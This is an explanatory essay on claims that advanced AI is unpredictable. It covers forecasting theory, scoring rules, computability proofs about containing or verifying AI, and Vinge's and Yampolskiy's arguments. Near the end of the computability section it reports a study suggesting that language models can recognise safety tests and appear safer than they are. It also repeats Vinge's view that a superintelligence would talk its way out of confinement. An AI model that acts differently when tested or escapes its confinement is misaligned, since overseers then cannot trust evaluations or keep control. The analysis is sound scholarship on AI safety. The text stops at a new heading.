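# Claims that the outcome of advanced AI cannot be predicted, and what they prove in debates about risk

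## What does it mean to say that an outcome cannot be predicted?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that nobody can know how more advanced AI will turn out. The claim comes up most often in arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most accounts of existential risk from AI concern superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which its makers might be unable to control. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies this danger, reports that the institute's research scientists expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Other people think the danger is small, and some think nobody can judge its size.

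Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants a permanent ban on building general superintelligence because he thinks nobody can predict what it would do. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared a program that schedules flights with a system able to do new physics. Engineers can list the ways the flight scheduler might go wrong and test for each, he argued, but they cannot list what the other system might invent, so they cannot verify that it is safe. The economist Tyler Cowen started from a similar premise but reached a different conclusion in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen wrote that when printing was new, people had no real notion of what it would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He concluded that the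 right response to predictions of disaster is "radical agnosticism", and that "we should take the plunge".

Yampolskiy and Cowen mean different things by "cannot predict". Yampolskiy is talking about what a particular machine will do, though he is very sure of the end result and has put the odds of extinction above 99%. Cowen is talking about the consequences for society over decades, and he considers every specific scenario, including extinction, pretty unlikely. To judge what either argument proves, we first need to know how strong its claim of unpredictability is and exactly what that claim covers.

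### Strong claims and weak ones

An outcome is unpredictable in principle if, under stated assumptions, no method could predict it, however much data, computing power or intelligence the forecaster had. Whether an outcome meets this definition depends largely on the assumptions. Even the throw of a die is predictable in principle if we assume that nature follows fixed laws and that an observer could measure the throw perfectly.

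An outcome is unpredictable in practice if people cannot predict it with the data, theory and computing power they have now. Better instruments or a better theory may later make it predictable. A long list of failed forecasts supports the claim that an outcome is unpredictable in practice, but to support the claim that it is unpredictable in principle, someone has to produce a proof or a law of physics and show that it applies to the case.

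Often people mean something more modest than either: forecasts exist and beat guesswork but are too unreliable for a given use. A rain forecast that is right four times in five is good enough for planning a picnic but not a rocket launch. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) seems to use this sense. It objects to AI systems that no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and says that laboratories should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. A forecast could be informative and still fall short of that standard. The letter's demand therefore does not depend on AI being unpredictable in principle, and showing that AI is partly predictable is not enough to answer it.

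### Steps, timing, outcome and odds

A forecaster may be unable to predict the steps of a process, its timing, its final outcome, or even the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Failure to predict one of these does not imply failure to predict the others. Yampolskiy's position depends on this, because he holds that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do from one moment to the next but that anyone can predict the final outcome. The two claims are consistent, but the second needs separate support, since being unable to predict the steps is no reason to be confident about the outcome.

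The timing of an event can be unpredictable even when its risk can be estimated. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the example of a house on a hillside. Structural engineers cannot predict when it will slide, but they can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope, the soil, the depth of the foundations and the severity of storms. Small risks also add up over time. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63.4%, so the event is more likely than not even though nobody can predict the year.

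Climate, the pattern of weather over many years, is much easier to predict than the weather on a distant day, though both belong to the same system. Tiny errors in the starting data throw a computer simulation of the weather off course within weeks, as Tetlock and colleagues note, so no one can say whether it will rain in Lyon on a given afternoon next spring. For climate, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025), scientists have well-defined quantities to measure, such as the distribution of temperatures and the rise in sea level, and physical models from which to derive statistical predictions. Those predictions have errors too, partly because they depend on how much fuel people burn. But meteorologists' inability to forecast the weather a month ahead is not a reason to reject climate predictions, which describe patterns over many years rather than the weather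 on particular days.

Climate has a predictable average because physical limits, such as the amount of energy arriving from the sun, keep the weather within bounds. It does not follow that the effects of AI have one too. Anyone who compares AI to climate has to say what would keep those effects within bounds.

### Knight, Keynes and the single case

The claim that we cannot know even the probabilities of an outcome is much stronger than the claim that the outcome is uncertain. For example, we cannot predict the next throw of a fair die, but we know that each face has a one in six chance of coming up.

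Statisticians separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the observer does not know and can be reduced with more information. An example in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) shows the difference, though he did not use these terms. One man knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. If they have to bet, the first man can do no better than treat the colours as equally likely, while the second gives red a 75% chance. The first man's disadvantage is epistemic, and counting the balls would remove it. Neither man could then say which colour will be drawn next, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatory. Knight saw that the distinction is hard to maintain, because complete knowledge of the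 hand and the balls might leave no chance. Yampolskiy is describing epistemic uncertainty when he complains that the inside of a neural network is a large matrix of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

Knight's better-known distinction is between risk and uncertainty. In cases of risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. An insurer can estimate roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones. In cases of uncertainty there is no such group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Knight had business judgment in mind, and gave the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where no one can attach a well-founded probability to an event.

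Forecasters would put Knight's point in terms of reference classes and base rates. A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely a new event is, and the base rate is how often the event occurs in that set. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, cite a base rate from 1970 to 2007 for death from terrorism in the United States, an annual risk of 1 in 3.5 million. They see no reference class for a war with North Korea or a cyberattack that leaves the country defenceless.

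Knight wrote that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so people can always form a class of similar cases if they interpret similarity loosely enough. But advanced AI might belong with the printing press and fossil fuels, where Cowen puts it, or with new weapons, or with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones. The base rate of disaster differs greatly between these classes, and forecasters cannot determine from statistics which one to use.

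John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made much the same distinction. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that about such matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Carpenter and colleagues think that AI presents a harder problem, because Knight and Keynes could name the event whose probability they lacked, whereas nobody can list all the ways in which an advanced AI system might do harm. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the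 system, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

The usual reply is that people have to act anyway, and that their actions reveal something like a probability. Suppose a town council turns down a $1 million flood wall that would prevent $50 million of damage. If its members care only about the expected cost in money, they have acted as if the chance of the flood were below 2%, even if none of them ever stated a number. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction on these grounds. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he proposed to treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Ludwig von Mises, an economist of the Austrian school, disagreed and thought it meaningless to apply the calculus of probability to single events.

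Knight and Keynes had both accepted much of what the reply asserts. Knight agreed that for someone facing an isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Keynes agreed that the need to decide compels people to behave as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability, but he asked where the numbers come from. In his account, people assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust that current prices already sum up the prospects, and copy one another. Opinions with so little basis can collapse suddenly. The flood wall example is also limited. The council's refusal gives only an upper bound on the probability, and it reflects the council's circumstances as well as its beliefs, since a council with no money would refuse however likely a flood was.

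The reply does establish that people can have a subjective probability for anything, meaning a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they believe it, but not that the number is reliable. The claim "No one can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe" is false if it means that no one can produce such a number, but it may well be true if it means that no one can produce one that others have reason to trust.

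### Scoring a probability

One advantage of numbers over words is that other people can check them. Mellers and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs plan's chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean higher odds.

Checking probabilities takes many forecasts, because a single result rarely refutes one. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. The simplest test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

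The Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell the rainy days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it does not. Mellers and colleagues take the question whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. Someone who gave him a 60% chance of staying scored 0.16 when he stayed, and would have scored 0.36 had he gone. (Some writers add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every figure.)

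Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the event's variability, and the second is the penalty for misstating the chance. For an event with a true chance of 90%, a forecast of 90% averages 0.09, a forecast of 99% about 0.098, and a forecast of 50% 0.25.

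The logarithmic score also rewards honesty but penalizes confident errors far more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Logarithmic score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
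| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic rules matters for rare disasters. Suppose that one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, although the first forecaster thought the event ten times as likely. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 4.61 and 6.91. A forecaster who had called the catastrophe impossible would have an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

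Researchers can use these tools to test whether probabilities for unique events carry any information. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments on political and economic questions. Mellers and colleagues, whose team won them, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, and the team's combined forecasts fell on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. The best participants were the "superforecasters", whom the organisers had selected for high accuracy in earlier rounds. Rounding the superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made their scores worse, so even the fine distinctions carried information. These results are evidence against the view that probabilities for single events are meaningless. They are weaker evidence against Keynes's view, because questions in such tournaments mostly close within a year or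 so, and the furthest of his examples lay 33 years ahead.

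## What do proofs about computers show about predicting AI?

Writers who argue that AI is unpredictable in principle most often cite proofs from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer could answer given unlimited time and memory. If these proofs apply to advanced AI, faster computers and more data will not make it predictable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) used these proofs to argue that perfect alignment, in which an AI system always acts in line with human values, is "mathematically unattainable" once AI becomes general enough.

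### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program with any input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists.

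Running a program is not always enough to find out whether it will stop. If it stops, we know the answer, but if it is still running after a year, we can't tell whether it ever will.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a program, Checker, that solves the halting problem.
2. Use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. If Checker's output is "finishes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
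3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker's output is "finishes", Contrary runs forever. If the output is "runs forever", Contrary finishes. Checker is wrong either way.
4. Checker was supposed never to be wrong, so it cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Checker to a library catalogue that records whether each book's author will write a sequel. One author decides to look up the entry for her own book and do the opposite, so whatever the librarian writes there will be wrong.

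Turing's proof shows that every procedure for checking whether programs finish or run forever fails on some program, though it may be right about others. The proof doesn't show that there is one program that every checker gets wrong. For any single program and input, either a checker that always prints "finishes" or one that always prints "runs forever" is correct, though we may not know which. A problem is undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases and no single procedure gets them all right.

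### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it doubles any number it receives. The theorem does not cover whether a program is less than 100 lines long, because that property concerns the program's text, and anyone can count the lines.

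The doubling example shows how the proof works. Suppose we had a procedure that recognises every doubling program, and we wanted to know whether some program M halts on an input w. We could write a new program that takes a number, runs M on w, ignores the result, and then doubles the number. This new program is a doubling program only if M halts on w, because otherwise it never reaches the doubling step. A procedure that recognised every doubling program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

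### A program that does harm if another program halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same argument to safety. They imagined a procedure, Harm, that could decide whether running any given program on any given data would harm people. They then described a program, HaltHarm, that takes a program T and an input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I, which can't hurt anyone because T is a pure calculation cut off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly if T halts, so anyone with Harm could solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no single procedure can judge every program safe or unsafe.

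Alfonseca and colleagues extended this argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, on data as complex as the state of the world, and that it could harm people. They called such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They concluded that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

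The words "lets it act otherwise" matter because without them, a checker could be safe by blocking every program, though it would be useless. A more useful checker would approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would not let a harmful one through as long as the definition of harm was right. Neither Turing's proof nor Rice's rules out such a checker.

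Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate methods could in the best case bring the error rate as close to zero as we like, though never to zero. They point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't eventually lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones with confidence. They doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence, but they grant that computability theory cannot settle the question.

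### Why reliable calculators exist

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same argument applies to calculators. Someone could write a program that first runs another program, T, and works as a calculator only if T halts, so no procedure can recognise every program that behaves like a calculator. But calculators are very reliable, because manufacturers write programs they understand rather than picking programs at random and then trying to find out what they do.

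Jaime Sevilla and John Burden argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge, 2021) that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones and can write them to be easier to check. They compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

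Mathematicians studying very small programs have settled individual cases of a problem that no procedure can solve in general. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, mathematicians had identified them only up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Individual cases can still be very hard, since one six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it halts.

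Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection that particular programs can be predictable. They think restricting the class of programs won't work for superintelligence, because a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general programming language and the whole state of the world as input. Sevilla and Burden replied that such problems are not arbitrary, so a machine could solve them without running arbitrary programs. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose what to compute for reasons. Sevilla and Burden did not claim that AI will be easy to predict, and they called the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

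Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of this but argue that the burden of proof lies on whoever calls a system safe. They add that, strictly speaking, nobody can meet that burden for a system able to run every possible program, and that large language models with access to external memory are such systems. They see no promising way to build highly intelligent systems without this ability.

They are right about the burden of proof, at least where a mistake would do great harm. An engineer who cannot show that a bridge will stand cannot defend it by saying that nobody has proved it will fall. But this rule about who must supply the evidence would be just as reasonable without Turing's proofs. Their stricter claim goes too far. An operating system must run whatever programs people give it, yet Sevilla and Burden cite a proof that one operating system works correctly. Engineers can prove,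 for example, that an operating system keeps each program out of the others' memory without predicting what any of the programs will compute. They might similarly prove that an AI system cannot use a certain communication channel, but that would not show that the messages it sends through permitted channels are harmless.

Today's AI systems also differ from calculators in that developers train them on data instead of writing their rules line by line. A developer trying to predict what a trained network will do is therefore more like someone handed an unknown program.

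### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should design an AI system to be safe from the start rather than try to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. Their first example is a simple neural network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers and so always finishes. If developers had a "judge", a program that marks each output as acceptable or not, they could in theory check the network's output for all 2^L possible inputs of L bits. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is therefore decidable, but for inputs of 1,000 bits they would have to check about 10^301 cases.

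They also suggest a less demanding method: run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any system that always halts, without anyone predicting what the system will do. Writing the judge is the hard part, because nobody knows how to express human values as a program.

The guarantee can fail when developers put a language model inside a loop, for example to build an agent that keeps working until it decides it has finished. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. They also propose giving the agent a goal of the form *U* = *R* − *C*, where *R* is the reward for what it achieves and *C* is a cost that grows with time and eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees that the agent halts, but the cost term does so only if the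 agent pursues the goal its developers gave it, which is part of what they wanted to verify.

Guaranteeing that a program halts is not enough by itself to make its safety decidable either. For example, a program could receive a number *n*, run another program T for *n* steps, and do harm if T has finished by then. This program always halts, but it is harmless for every *n* if and only if T never halts, so deciding whether it is safe is as hard as the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' network avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length. They add that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned or make the check practical to run.

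### Undecidable or just too expensive?

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could list all its possible states and check each one. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks how much this helps.

For systems with unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a computer can list the axioms. Unlike Rice's theorem, this applies to individual programs, because some of those statements say that a particular program never halts. An AI system could therefore be safe even if its safety can't be proved from the chosen axioms. But Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think this is true of any system people want to build,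 and engineers who need a proof can look for a design that has one.

Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search can take too much computation. In the worst case the problem is "PSPACE-hard", meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size. On the standard assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, no fast method solves every case. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A computer could in principle find the best move in every position by working backwards from the final ones, but no computer could finish the job. Still, a worst-case result reveals little about typical cases. In chess, any club player can see that many positions are won.

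Whether a guarantee holds for finite systems of every size is again undecidable, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This is because a finite structure can encode the complete record of a program's run, and a complete record exists if and only if the program halts. The result matters less in practice, because a company that deploys an AI system knows what hardware the system uses.

Other papers report similar computational difficulty for narrower problems. Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that verifying safety is "coNP-complete", even with some tolerance for error. Roughly, one harmful input shows that a system is unsafe, but no known method can always confirm that there are none without a nearly exhaustive search. Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to fit any yes-or-no rule on a given number of inputs, and that it counts as safe only if it is harmless on every possible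 input. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists comparable results for actual types of neural network, including a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems need not be hard to verify.

Results about how much computation a problem requires support a weaker conclusion than undecidability does. They are evidence that an AI system's safety is unpredictable in practice, but they leave open that a better method, or a system designed to be easier to check, could make checking feasible in the cases that matter.

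### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's most ambitious claim concerns AI systems that change their own code. Suppose programs rewrite themselves according to a rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further technical conditions, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will change its status as safe or unsafe. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, because keeping the same safety status after a rewrite is a property of what a program does.

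Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety. The inference fails because it moves from a claim about all programs in general to a claim about each single program. Imagine a program that prints a number and then replaces itself with a version that prints the next number. What it does changes at every step, forever, but it is easy to prove that it will only ever print numbers. This program is nothing like a general AI, but the theorem has no condition about intelligence, so the claim about general AI needs a separate argument. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small set of changes, and that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

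In a related argument, Gumbau Mezquita holds that an AI able to check a general AI must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. In proof-carrying code, which Gumbau Mezquita discusses, the AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action, and a small, fast program checks the proof. However, the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complicated.

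### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do takes about as much work as running it. A counter that starts at zero and goes up by three at every step is reducible, because we can multiply to find that it will stand at 3,000,000 after a million steps. The standard example of an irreducible process is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours.

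Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that any truly autonomous agent is unpredictable for this reason. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that its surroundings do not fully determine, generates actions from its own internal logic, and can observe and change its environment. If it can also pursue arbitrary goals, someone could give it the goal of imitating any computer, using the environment as memory. Determining whether the agent will ever reach a certain state then becomes the halting problem. Azadi infers that for some starting states there is no shortcut to predicting what the agent will do.

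The argument shows that there is at least one question about such an agent that no procedure can answer for every starting state. The same is true of an ordinary laptop, if we imagine it with unlimited memory. The argument doesn't show that the questions people care about are undecidable.

A further problem with Azadi's formal definition is that no process whose running time grows without limit can meet it. The definition requires the shortest description of a process's output, given its input, to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the program's text already describes the output, given the input, and it stays the same length however long the program runs.

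Where irreducibility in the ordinary sense holds, it limits only how fast we can predict. Developers can run a copy of a system in advance, on a faster machine or in a test environment. They may also know general facts about a process whose steps they can't foresee, for instance that a chess program will make only legal moves. Azadi thinks AI cannot have genuine autonomy and does not apply the argument to it, and recommends external controls and rigorous verification for AI systems.

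### Guarantees, odds and typical cases

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from this mathematics, that misalignment is inevitable. They set out their reasoning informally in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They argue that a sufficiently general AI will meet true statements that it cannot prove, so it will have to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, and its behaviour may become unpredictable. Any system that tries to control it will have the same limits. But a statement that nobody can prove need not have anything to do with harm. People cannot settle every statement of arithmetic either, yet some people are reliably honest. The researchers also ran experiments in which language models debated ten ethical topics, but these measured how easily the models changed their opinions and did not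 test the mathematical claim.

Großmann's position is more modest than the paper's title suggests. Großmann accepts that developers may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and denies only that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI. Großmann supports this with the worst-case proofs and with evidence that monitoring and training are imperfect.

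The table sets out how far each result reaches.

| Result | Which programs it covers | Certainty or probability | Worst or typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Rice | All programs at once | Certainty | Worst |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | All programs at once | Certainty; they allow that a small error rate may be achievable | Worst |
| Melo and colleagues | Systems built to halt | Certainty | Every case, though checking them all may cost too much |
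| Gumbau Mezquita, fixed finite system | One given system | Certainty | Worst |
| Gumbau Mezquita, self-rewriting systems | All programs at once | Certainty | Worst |
| Yao | All systems of a flexible type | Certainty, and some tolerance for error | Worst |
| Azadi | Each autonomous agent, over all its starting states | Certainty | Some starting states |
| Großmann | AI in open-ended use | Reliable guarantees | Worst-case proofs, plus evidence from actual systems |

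None of these results gives the probability that a particular AI system will do harm in ordinary use. Developers usually estimate this probability by testing. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any finite set of tests, someone could construct a system that passes them all and misbehaves everywhere else, but adds that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident.

If testers draw their inputs at random from the same source as the inputs in real use, they can estimate how likely the system is to fail. A system that fails on a fraction *p* of inputs will pass *n* such tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails one time in a thousand has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so a system that passes them all probably fails less often than that. Reaching the same confidence about a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million tests. Even that rate may be too high for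 a widely used system, because a billion uses a day would produce about a thousand failures daily.

This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues that casts doubt on this assumption. After they trained language models on texts describing how evaluations work, the models refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that a model that can recognise a test can look safer than it is.

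## Can people predict something more intelligent than they are?

The halting problem applies to all programs, regardless of their intelligence. A separate argument for unpredictability holds that people cannot foresee what a mind more intelligent than theirs will do. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave this argument its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to create an intelligence greater than their own between 2005 and 2030, and called this event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded".

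Vinge's reasoning was partly about speed. He expected greater minds to make faster progress and use it to create still greater minds. The best precedent he could find was the rise of humans, who can try out a plan in their heads, while other animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they had to fill in the details of such a future and couldn't. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes Vinge's recollection that he sent the editor John Campbell a story of this kind, and that Campbell rejected it and told him nobody could write it.

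Vinge offered an analogy rather than a proof, and he made predictions about the time after the singularity. He thought human extinction was possible and that the new minds would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also argued that people could not keep such a mind confined for long, because it would talk its way out. So he cannot have meant that we know nothing about what would follow.

Vinge also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which would be like a human one running much faster, from a strongly superhuman mind, which would be better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. People could in theory work out what a merely faster mind would decide, but too late for the answer to be useful. They might never work out the decisions of a mind that was better in kind.

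### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn Vinge's intuition into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever she predicts it would do.
3. She is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person exists.

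The third step works only if she can predict all the decisions, or at least the difficult ones. Someone can predict that a chess champion will take an undefended queen without being able to play like a champion. Arbital adds that the argument can fail in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best course of action. In noughts and crosses, for example, an experienced player never loses, and no machine can play better.

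The proof also assumes that the person works without help. A weak chess player with a copy of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could predict its moves by running the copy. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". Developers of advanced AI could run copies too, but a copy would reliably predict the original only if it received the same inputs, and developers cannot know in advance every input the system will receive.

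Where the proof holds, it shows only that a predictor less intelligent than the superintelligence will sometimes fail. An equally intelligent one might still succeed, so the proof does not establish that a superintelligence is unpredictable in principle.

Yampolskiy's theorem is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter system will take, even if they know its final goals. People can still make statistical predictions that beat guesswork. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself to play, did not know which move their program would make next but knew it would try to win.

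He also collects other writers' proposals for what people could still predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the world would settle into whatever state best fitted the values the superintelligence's creators had given it. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule some futures out. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to energy. It suggests that any power source a superintelligence built would probably be one that humans had at least considered, because the physics is so well understood.

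These proposals help less than they seem to. Bostrom's second prediction assumes that the creators succeed in passing on their values, which is the point in dispute. Physics rules out many machines, but it permits both human extinction and a long, prosperous future.

Yampolskiy infers from the theorem that "100% safe AI" will always be impossible, though he accepts that AI can be made safer. The theorem doesn't support this inference, because guaranteeing that a system will never do a certain thing doesn't require predicting what it will do instead.

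### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accepts that people cannot predict the actions of a smarter agent but thinks they can often predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess the same next move for either man, the best one he could see. He still expects Kasparov to win because he believes Kasparov is the better player, and a loss would count against that belief.

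As a program gets better at chess, we become less confident about its next move and more confident about the final result. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty".

A thought experiment on the same page shows that the two kinds of confidence are separate. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and have to give a probability for each of its possible moves. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5% and be perfectly calibrated. Now suppose you are playing RandomBlue instead, a program that draws its moves at random from your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same as before, but you are much more likely to win.

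You would also react differently to a surprising move from each program. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has found something you missed, and you become less confident of winning. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it has blundered. So by knowing how skilled Deep Blue is, you can predict the result better than you could from your probabilities for its moves alone. Arbital explains that this can happen only because you lack the computing power to follow every line of play to the end.

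Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure that they will arrive. For this, he says, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently, and knows the city well enough. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

### Hard calls and easy calls

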